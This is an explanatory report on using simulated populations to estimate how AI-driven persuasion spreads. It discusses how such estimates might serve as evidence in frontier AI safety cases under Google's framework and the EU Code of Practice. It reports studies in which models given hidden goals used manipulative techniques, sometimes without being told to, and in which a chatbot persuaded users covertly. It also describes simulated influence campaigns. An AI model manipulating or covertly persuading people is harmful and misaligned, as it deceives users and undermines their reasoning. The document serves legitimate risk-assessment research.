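# Social Simulation as Evidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases for Persuasion Risk

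## What are a safety case, a social simulation and a spread estimate?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Some countries require one before licensing a nuclear plant, a railway or an offshore oil installation, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) have recently become interested in the format. Persuasion is one of the risks an AI safety case may have to cover. AI systems can change what people believe and do, and across millions of users those changes could damage a society, for instance by weakening trust in its institutions.

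A social simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people interact, and researchers use it to study outcomes for the whole group. Some researchers now run AI-driven influence campaigns inside such models to produce a spread estimate, which is a count of the simulated people each campaign reaches or influences. It is an open question whether a spread estimate can serve as evidence in a safety case.

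### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases were a response to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that they had followed design rules, and critics came to think that this did not push companies to search their whole systems for dangers. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the format to AI and described it in four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

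A safety case's objective defines what "safe enough" means. In their worked sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. They expect early AI safety cases to use a looser objective, such as showing that the system lacks a certain dangerous capability.

The argument breaks the objective down into claims. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the argument must support. Evidence is what a claim rests on: take an item of it away and the claim loses support. Buhl and colleagues mention test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement and records of a company's plans and procedures. The argument also has to explain why this evidence is good enough. Scope covers the conditions under which all of it holds: which version of the model, with which safeguards, open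 to which users and for how long. (Some information only fixes what a claim means, and safety engineers treat that as context, apart from the evidence.)

A short example, simplified from their sketch:

- Claim: the system gives a novice no meaningful help in building a weapon that could kill thousands.
- Argument: experts set the level at which such help would become dangerous, and the system scored below it, with a margin for later improvement.
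- Evidence: the test report, the record of the expert consultation, and a forecast of how much better tools could make the system.

A reviewer can challenge specific steps in this argument. The experts may have set the threshold too high, or the testers may have failed to get the model's best performance. Critics in safety engineering have long objected that a well-organized safety case can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

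### Why persuasion fits the format badly

The format suits a threat that has steps. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models one such threat, a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic, in stages that run from the number of people with the means and the intent, through technical and operational success, to the number of deaths that would follow. Righetti identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today, and proposes capability thresholds that would show AI eroding them. A randomised trial could test whether one of these thresholds has been met.

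The estimates are imprecise. Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI crossed two of the thresholds and nobody added safeguards. But each stage has its own evidence, and an attack has to get through every stage. If a developer shows that one barrier still holds, that is evidence about the whole threat, and a safeguard at one stage lowers the total risk.

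Persuasion often has no such stage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes risk that builds up through the repetition, order and feedback of many exchanges. In its example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, breaks no rule and could pass a test. Over many sessions, the assistant picks up which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings of the disagreement.

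Harm of this kind is also hard to document afterwards. A slow change in someone's confidence leaves no record as clear as a dangerous instruction, which an inspector can copy and examine. The cause is uncertain too, since a user who grows isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation. A tester also has to decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that fares badly. Li and colleagues argue largely from research on social media and do not show that such harm is common. Even so, they are right that a developer who finds no problems in a sample of answers cannot conclude that months of use are safe.

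Deliberate campaigns come closer to the weapons pattern. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong et al., 2026) divides an influence campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance through content production and amplification to evaluation, and a platform could in principle interrupt several of them. But each post and account can look ordinary on its own. The coordination shows only across accounts and over time, so a developer who tests a model's outputs one at a time will miss it.

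Capability tests in general have this limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that they measure what a model can do but don't directly measure the risk it poses, and that many serious harms emerge only once companies build a model into products and deploy it at scale. Buhl and colleagues focused on capabilities because developers' own safety frameworks do, but acknowledged in a footnote that safety cases may need arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use.

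### Two kinds of social simulation

The older kind of social simulation is the agent-based model, in which simulated people follow rules written by the modeller. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* lists three components of such a model: agents, an environment for them to act in, and interactions between them. The modeller gives each simulated person a rule, such as "repost a claim once three contacts have posted it". The computer then applies the rules in repeated rounds and records the state of the population.

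The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, which *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses as a reference point for newer methods. In Schelling's model, residents with only a mild preference about their neighbours sort themselves into segregated districts, although no rule requires it. Later models use real data. In *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling*, Puri, Hassler and colleagues (2024) downloaded the posting histories of more than ten thousand users of a network known for sharing misinformation and used these to rebuild the network. They then seeded the copy with posts from the original and compared how the posts spread in each. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) notes a long-standing criticism of agent-based models, that they depend on hand-written behavioural rules.

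The newer kind is the LLM-simulated population, in which a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, plays the people. At each turn, the program gives the LLM a description of one simulated person and what that person can currently see, then carries out the action the LLM returns. Some designs mix the two kinds. For example, *SocioVerse2* includes populations in which LLMs play the core users and written rules control the ordinary ones.

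An early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), put 25 LLM-played characters in a small simulated town. The LLM, rather than a hand-written rule, determined when a character passed on a piece of news. It also made the characters unusually polite and cooperative. One of them, Isabella, rarely turned down a suggestion and gradually took on other characters' interests as her own. The researchers suspected that this came from the training that makes chatbots helpful. This is a problem for a study of persuasion, since a population of agreeable characters may be easier to persuade than a real one.

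### What a spread estimate counts

A spread estimate is a simulated figure for how many people an AI-driven influence effort reaches or changes, and how fast. The same small town illustrates the idea, though without an AI campaign. At the start, only Isabella knew that she was planning a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew, a rise from 4% to 52%. The researchers searched the characters' stored memories to confirm that they had heard the news. Five of the twelve other characters who had heard came to the party. The figure therefore depends on whether it counts the people who know about something or those who act on it, which here was a much smaller number.

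The difference matters more when the simulation contains a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues simulated a social media platform with 10,000 LLM-played civilians and added 1,000 accounts that worked for an influence operation. They also ran each simulation without the operation, to subtract the change that would have happened anyway. In one experiment the operation tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In the other it tried to lower trust in public institutions.

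About 49% of the civilians had recorded contact with the operation's accounts in both experiments. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia rose by 0.13 more than it did without the operation, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 more. A figure for reach alone would not have shown that the second shift was more than twice the first. Olejnik and colleagues state that none of these figures estimates real-world persuasion. The figures describe what happened inside the simulator, under the assumptions the researchers chose.

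A spread estimate differs from a measurement of one conversation largely because influence can also travel second-hand. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed LLM agents in networks of 18 to 42 accounts, connected in patterns taken from real Twitter circles, and told one or two agents to persuade the rest. Over ten rounds, agents with no such instruction passed on the persuaders' positions. This second-hand influence was smaller than that of direct contact but still measurable. The study examined how LLM agents influence each other and did not try to reproduce human opinion, so its result is a reason to look for second-hand influence in people but does not show how strong it is there.

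Spread is a common subject in this field. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of 29 papers on LLM-based models, found that eight of the papers made some attempt to validate the spread of information, emotions, attitudes or norms.

### Why a developer might want one

Developers already have a way to measure persuasion in individuals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them one way, and others read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, everyone gave a final view and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part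 of a bonus payment. The model changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance, but the results in health were weaker and mixed.

A trial like this measures one person talking to one model. Akbulut and colleagues say it "only partially addresses" manipulation of groups or whole societies, and they did not test using a model to write material for influence campaigns. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

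A model's effect on a whole population is hard to calculate from its effect on individuals. Suppose a trial found that a model changes one mind in fifty, and ten million people use the model. Multiplication gives 200,000 changed minds, but the true figure could be well above or below that. Some of those people will persuade friends who have never used the model, others will meet friends who talk them out of their new view, and a view that seems popular may attract people for that reason alone. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* argues that nobody can predict such a system by "multiplying-up" its parts in isolation, and gives this as a reason to simulate.

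The direct alternative to simulation would be an experiment on a society. A developer would have to release a manipulative model to one population, keep it from a comparable one, and see what harm followed. Akbulut and colleagues already consider it indefensible to cause real harm to trial participants, and the objection grows with the number of people involved. Developers can observe what happens after an ordinary release, and Buhl and colleagues want them to update their safety cases with what they learn, but that information arrives after the decision to release. A simulation can be run before that decision without harming anyone.

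That makes a spread estimate attractive but does not make it evidence. Published practice gives little guidance on whether it should count as evidence. Buhl and colleagues accept mathematical models as a type of evidence, but their example is a forecast of how much a model's capabilities will grow after release. Olejnik and colleagues offer their simulator for research and defensive exercises. Much of the answer therefore has to come from reasoning and from fields that have relied on simulations for longer.

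Which claims in a safety case, if any, can depend on a spread estimate for support? One possible claim is that a campaign using the model could reach half the users of a platform, which would give the developer a reason to add safeguards. Another is that capping the number of accounts per customer cuts that reach by a third. This claim compares two runs of the same simulation, and some of the simulation's errors may affect both runs alike. The claim that would support releasing the model is that even a determined campaign would change too few people to matter, and it could fail if real people are easier to influence than the simulated ones.

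## What must developers show about persuasion risk, and what evidence do they give?

Companies' own safety frameworks and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI determine what developers must show about persuasion. Neither requires a spread estimate by name. Google's framework has an explicit threshold for persuasion, so it is useful for identifying the claims such an estimate might support.

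### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) commits the company to testing its most capable models for a few severe risks before release. Google builds the tests around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so.

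One CCL concerns harmful manipulation, the frameworks' name for the risk that AI changes beliefs or behaviour in ways that lead to serious harm. A model reaches this level if, in its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and research on the subject nascent, and warns that the definition may change substantially.

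The definition covers both individuals and society. A trial can measure whether talking to a model changes people's beliefs. Whether those changes would add up to severe harm depends on how many people have such conversations, what they do afterwards and how everyone else responds.

The wording also ties the level to interactions with the model. A Google DeepMind (2026) blog post described the level as concerning "direct human-AI interactions". Someone who reads a post written by an AI has arguably not interacted with the model, and someone who hears the model's argument from a friend has not. Much of what a spread estimate counts therefore falls outside the capability and could matter only as part of the resulting harm.

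Google tests for the level with "early warning evaluations". It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, because a model may improve between full assessments. Google can base this threshold on test results, expert judgement and other information. If a model crosses it, Google analyses the risk more closely and prepares a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the threshold instead.

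If Google finds that a model has not reached a critical capability level (CCL), it treats the risk as acceptable and can release the model without a safety case. Some risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, also have a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but manipulation does not. Once a model reaches the manipulation CCL, Google must add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and supplement that assessment with a safety case. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model externally.

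According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case could consist of an argument that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Under Google's rules, the company makes that argument before a safety case is due, in an assessment that doesn't have to be written as one.

### Where a spread estimate could enter

Google's framework does not mention simulated populations, though its wording appears to allow them at two points.

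A spread estimate could help Google decide whether a model has reached the CCL. If a trial shows that the model changes minds in conversations about voting, Google still has to judge whether this would reasonably result in severe additional harm, and a simulated campaign could inform that judgement. A high estimate would be a reason to treat the CCL as reached, and a low one would be a reason not to. If Google decided that the model had not reached the CCL, it would not have to write a safety case, so a mistaken low estimate based on weak evidence could keep the risk from ever getting the fuller review.

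A spread estimate could also help developers assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The factors Google lists for this assessment include how well the safeguards work, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, how widely the company will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. A simulation is most directly relevant to the consequences of misuse and the scale of deployment. For example, it could compare campaigns with and without a cap on accounts.

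Google asks how much a release would increase the likelihood of harm, so other public models matter too. If a campaign could reach the same number of people with a rival's model that is already public and has weaker safeguards, the added risk may be small even if the simulated reach is large. A single spread estimate would not measure this increase. The developer would need one run with the new model and another with the tools that campaigners already have.

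Google already relies on claims about society in another part of the framework. For each CCL, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. For manipulation, it recommends "Security level 2+", which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It argues against measures that would slow innovation much more. Its reasons are that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

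Both reasons are predictions about how a population would respond to a campaign, and Google offers no data for either. Researchers build social simulations to explore such predictions. A simulation could track how fast a false claim spreads and whether warnings or corrections catch up with it. If harm turned out to be fast or the defences weak, Google would have less reason to stop at this level of security.

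### What the European Union asks for

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define manipulation mainly by its outcome. The European Commission published the voluntary Code in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply with the Act.

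The Code's safety and security chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess in their most capable models. It defines the risk as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition includes the targeted population, while Google's CCL starts from conversations with a model and refers to society only through the scale of the harm.

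For each of these risks, signatories commit to evaluating the model, modelling the risk and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The Code lists simulations as one possible evaluation method, along with benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and studies with human users. The risk modelling must build on written scenarios of how the harm could occur. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

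A spread estimate fits best under risk modelling, because it works out what a given scenario would lead to. The list of evaluation methods includes "simulations", but the word could refer to a single simulated user or a simulated computer network as easily as to a simulated population. Even if a method is permitted, a regulator may not accept its results. The Code expects evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their findings should hold outside the test, and a simulated population would have to meet that requirement too.

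Akbulut and colleagues see definitions based on outcomes as impractical before release, when a developer can reliably observe how a model behaves but not the harm it will do. They therefore count the use of manipulative techniques as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. Social simulation is another way to address the problem, since it produces artificial outcomes that developers can examine before real ones occur.

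### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would instead address the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under that version, no persuasion test score, however high, could trigger the framework's safeguards.

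The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion either. The company acknowledged the risk but did not think the capability was understood well enough to include in its commitments. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities, along with weapons and cybersecurity.

If a company's framework has no persuasion threshold, a spread estimate cannot inform any decision under that framework. The company may still need an estimate under the Code, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk even if the company's framework omits it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

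### What trials with people have found

The most detailed evidence on a Google model comes from the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, who recruited participants through crowd-working platforms. About a third of the participants in each domain read the one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest talked to the same model, which also had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive or invent facts. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

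The researchers measured beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards had argued for, and as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For behaviour, they separated steps that cost nothing, such as asking to see an adviser, from those that involved money.

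The table compares the model, when instructed to manipulate, with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between them. A dagger (†) marks figures whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Step without cost | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
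| Step with money | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |

On public policy, about 49% of participants who initially opposed the model's position agreed with it after talking to the model, compared with 31% after reading cards. The gap was much smaller for actions. About 40% signed a petition after talking to the model and 34% after reading cards. For donations, the figures were 15% and 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

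A developer who bases a simulation on the figure for flipped beliefs will therefore assume a far more persuasive model than one who uses the figure for donations. A belief counts as flipped even if it only moves from 49 to 51. Participants gave their final ratings during the same session, so the results do not show how long any change lasted.

The odds ratios also depend on what the model is compared with. In the health experiments, the cards took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. Without instructions to manipulate, the model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%). Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, which the researchers think may come from its built-in safeguards on health topics. The weak result may therefore reflect the persuasive cards and the model's poor conversation as much as any resistance in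 the participants.

Results also differed significantly by country in all twelve tests, one for each outcome in each domain. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed in only 5 of 12. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often on policy and health but were more willing to act.

These comparisons pool the people who talked to the model with those who read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not how much more the AI added in one country than in another. Akbulut and colleagues are still right to warn against assuming that results from one place hold in another. A developer who uses a persuasion rate from British participants to simulate a campaign in India would need evidence that the rate applies there.

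### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, how often the model used manipulative techniques. They used an LLM to check every response in the policy experiments for eight such techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

More manipulation did not bring a matching rise in success. On policy, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any outcome. The share of flipped beliefs, for instance, was about 49% for one and 46% for the other. Beliefs were less likely to change in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. None of the techniques was significantly associated with what participants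 did. There were exceptions outside policy, such as in health, where the instruction to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs.

The LLM that did the checking also makes errors. Its labels matched expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set that the researchers had filled with difficult cases. The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, but checking errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 30.3% to 8.8%.

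Tests of propensity are cheap because they don't need human participants, and outsiders can run them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test that counts how often a model tries to persuade. In August 2025, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, though less often on plainly harmful ones. In a later round, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Such a test is useful for checking safeguards, because a model that refuses to persuade cannot help a campaign, but it doesn't measure how often attempts succeed, so it can't supply the persuasion rate for an estimate of spread.

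### What happened when simulated users replaced people

Akbulut and colleagues are sceptical of tests that rely on simulated users. They regard manipulation as an interaction between two parties that succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a simulated user is informative only to the extent that it resembles a real one.

Their own data include a direct comparison between simulated and human participants. They also generated synthetic conversations in which a second LLM played the participant as one of four characters, with high or low knowledge of the topic and high or low resistance to advice. In these conversations, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of responses when instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when not. Both figures are more than double those from conversations with people.

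The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how simulated participants behave in conversation. Some of it could also come from the prompts, since the researchers were free to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see the output. The two conditions ranked in the same order with simulated users as with people, but the rates changed. This gives some reason to trust a simulation that compares two safeguards, and to doubt one that has to supply an absolute figure.

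The comparison covers only what the model did. It does not test whether the simulated participants changed their minds as often as people would, and an estimate of spread depends on that rate. The simulation exaggerated the problem here, but errors in simulated persuasion could instead understate the risk.

### How Google used this evidence for its own models

Google first used the method in a release decision for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study of 610 participants in Britain, with 421 in the chatbot group and 189 who read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro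 had not reached the CCL.

Google also used simulated users in that assessment, but only to measure the model's propensity to manipulate. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective. Because the CCL concerns what a model can do to people, Google based its decision mainly on the study with human participants.

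An outside group also tested the model with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This is reassuring about what the model will write on request, but less informative about persuasion that is not overtly harmful, which may make up most of a campaign.

The conclusion warrants caution for two reasons. A study of this size could miss a modest increase in persuasiveness, so finding no significant difference between the two models does not show that they are equally persuasive. Google's report also does not state what odds ratio would have crossed the alert threshold, so an outsider cannot check how far below it the results were. In his review, *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained more generally that the report withholds key information or makes it hard to understand, though he saw no frontier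 safety problem with the model itself.

Google now covers the subject at greater length. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fourteen pages on harmful manipulation, with separate parts on threat models, the CCL assessment and outside testing. The chapter on misuse safeguards has headings for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

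### The step from individuals to large-scale harm

Google's threshold refers to harm "at severe scale", and the Code refers to large populations, but the published trials measure the effect of one conversation on one person. They are still a sensible first check, because a model that cannot change anyone's mind in conversation is a poor tool for changing a society's views that way. But Gemini 3 Pro did change minds, which leaves the question of how much harm would follow.

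A new model may be no more persuasive per conversation than its predecessor and still do more damage if it is cheaper to run or far more people use it, so comparing the two models is not enough to assess the risk.

For cyberattacks, Google published more of its reasoning about how test results relate to harm. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google can then use test results to estimate how much cheaper a model might make an attack. The manipulation part of the same report has no equivalent analysis. It lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms as possible outcomes and says Google concentrated on the areas its experts considered least remote, before describing the trial.

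Google writes in that report that its updated method focuses more directly on the additional harm a model may cause in the real world, and less on capability in isolation. For manipulation, the report contains no calculation that converts belief change in the trial into a number of people harmed.

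## How does a simulation turn measured persuasion into an estimate of spread?

To turn the results of a persuasion trial into an estimate of how many people would be affected, a developer has to estimate how many people encounter the AI's message, how likely one encounter is to change a belief, how long the change lasts, how likely the person is to pass the message on, how many others they reach, and how platforms and opponents respond. A social simulation assigns each of these factors a value or a rule and computes their combined effect.

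Experiments provide good estimates of how much beliefs change and some estimates of how long the change lasts. Platform data can show who follows whom and who posts most. For the other links, modellers mostly assume a value or let an LLM decide.

### A chain worked by hand

Suppose that each person who shares a message reaches 50 others. The message convinces 10% of them, and 18% of those it convinces share it in turn. On average, each sharer then creates

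R = 50 × 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.9

new sharers. Those 0.9 sharers create another 0.81, and so on. The series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 1/(1 − R), so one initial sharer leads to an expected total of 10 sharers, including the first. Together they reach 500 people and convince 50.

If the share who pass the message on rises from 18% to 19.6%, R becomes 0.98 and the expected chain grows to 50 sharers, who convince 250 people. Raising the share by less than a tenth therefore makes the result five times as large. At 20%, R is exactly 1 and the sum is no longer finite. When R is above 1, each round of sharing is on average larger than the last, and the message keeps spreading until there are too few new people left to reach.

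For small errors, the percentage error in the length of the chain is about R/(1 − R) times the percentage error in R. That multiplier is 1 when R is 0.5, 9 when R is 0.9 and 49 when R is 0.98. Since R is the product of three inputs, a 1% error in any one of them causes a 1% error in R. A developer with good reason to put R near 0.3 can use rough inputs, but when R is close to 1, ordinary measurement error is enough to change the prediction from a campaign that dies out to one that keeps growing.

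Even good experiments have errors of this size. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters held about 1,000 conversations with members of the public and moved average agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 9.7). The table uses a similar margin, 1.5 points either way, for the 10% in the example.

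| Share convinced | R | Expected sharers |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 11% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 11.5% | 1.04 | no finite value |

The formula holds only if everyone a sharer reaches is new to the message, the rates stay the same in every round, and nobody argues against the message. Real networks don't meet these conditions. For example, friends have friends in common, so a sharer will reach some people who have already heard the message. If that is true of half of the 50 people a sharer reaches, and a second hearing has no effect, R drops to 0.45 and the chain to 1.8 sharers.

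The formula also gives only an average and doesn't show how fast sharing happens. If the 50 contacts act independently, about 40% of chains end with the first sharer, and a few very long chains pull the average up to 10.

A simulation can relax these conditions by giving each person their own contacts, habits and memory. Relaxing them does not generally remove the threshold, which comes from multiplying the same rates over many rounds.

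### Who encounters the message

Most persuasion trials don't measure this link because they pay people to talk to the model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

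The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, those shifts amount to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 for the covert persuasion. Among ten million users, that would mean 2.1 million changed votes from the conversation and 100,000 from the covert persuasion. The covert effect might be zero, since the interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

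One reason is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues had picked a topic related to jobs and money so that it would come up often. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the group, so they added economic news and question suggestions to the platform. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for people who never encountered the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A modeller therefore can't just multiply the effect from a paid trial by an exposure rate, because exposure in ordinary use may be weaker.

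The experiment may understate the worst case, because its instruction was deliberately restrained and a company could also train a model to persuade. It is also weak evidence about campaigns on social media, where exposure depends on the feed. Simulations of such campaigns usually have a written rule that determines which posts each user sees. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), for example, each simulated user received up to 100 recommended posts per round, half from accounts they followed and half from other accounts chosen at random.

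### How far a belief moves, and for how long

The persuasive effect of a conversation is the step in this estimate with the best human data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

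Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a simulation that assumes a large effect from microtargeting needs other evidence for it. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, so a persuasion estimate from chats will probably be too high to simulate a campaign that works through posts.

The modeller also has to convert the 9.4-point shift into a percentage of people convinced, which need not be 9.4%. The shift could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides, and the two have different consequences for who shares the message. The conversion is an assumption unless the experiment reports how many people crossed the midpoint.

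Some of the effect of talking to a chatbot fades within weeks. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. If people share a message within hours of reading it, this fading hardly affects R, but it reduces the number who still hold the view on election day. A simulation of a year-long campaign has to extrapolate well beyond these measurements.

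In later rounds, the persuader may be a friend rather than the AI. In the experiments with debaters, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points in conversation, and AI moved it by 8.2 points more. If the 10% in the worked example was the AI's rate and friends did worse in the same proportion, friends would convince about 3.6%. R would then be 0.33, and the chain would contain only 1.5 sharers.

Friends may be more persuasive than that, because people trust them more than they trust a stranger in an experiment. A campaign could also have AI accounts join the discussion wherever someone shares its message. These experiments didn't measure a rate for either case, yet replacing the AI's rate with the friend's rate changes R by 0.57, several times the margin of error in the table above.

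### Who passes it on, and to whom

The closest human evidence on whether people pass on a message is about petition signing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But signing a petition takes little effort and is fairly private, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone recommended the petition to a friend.

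They also found that the AI's effects on attitudes and on signatures were almost uncorrelated, which is a problem for the chain. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

The worked example counts only sharers whom the message convinced. Suppose that ten of the 50 people each sharer reaches already agree with the message, and that it prompts 2% of them to share it. This raises R by 0.2, from 0.9 to 1.1, without the message convincing any more of the 50.

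Simulations seldom use a measured value for how likely a person is to share a message. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors*, a random draw with a threshold of 0.5 determines whether a simulated user takes an action such as resharing, and the LLM only writes the text. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025), sharing depends on how well an item matches the person's preferences, how popular it already is and a score for the person's "naivety". Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that modellers have often assumed such rules because they seemed to make sense.

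The alternative is to let the LLM choose whether to share. The sharing rate then depends on the LLM, which may share posts differently than people do. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulated network of LLM-played users, misinformation spread more slowly than researchers commonly observe on real social media.

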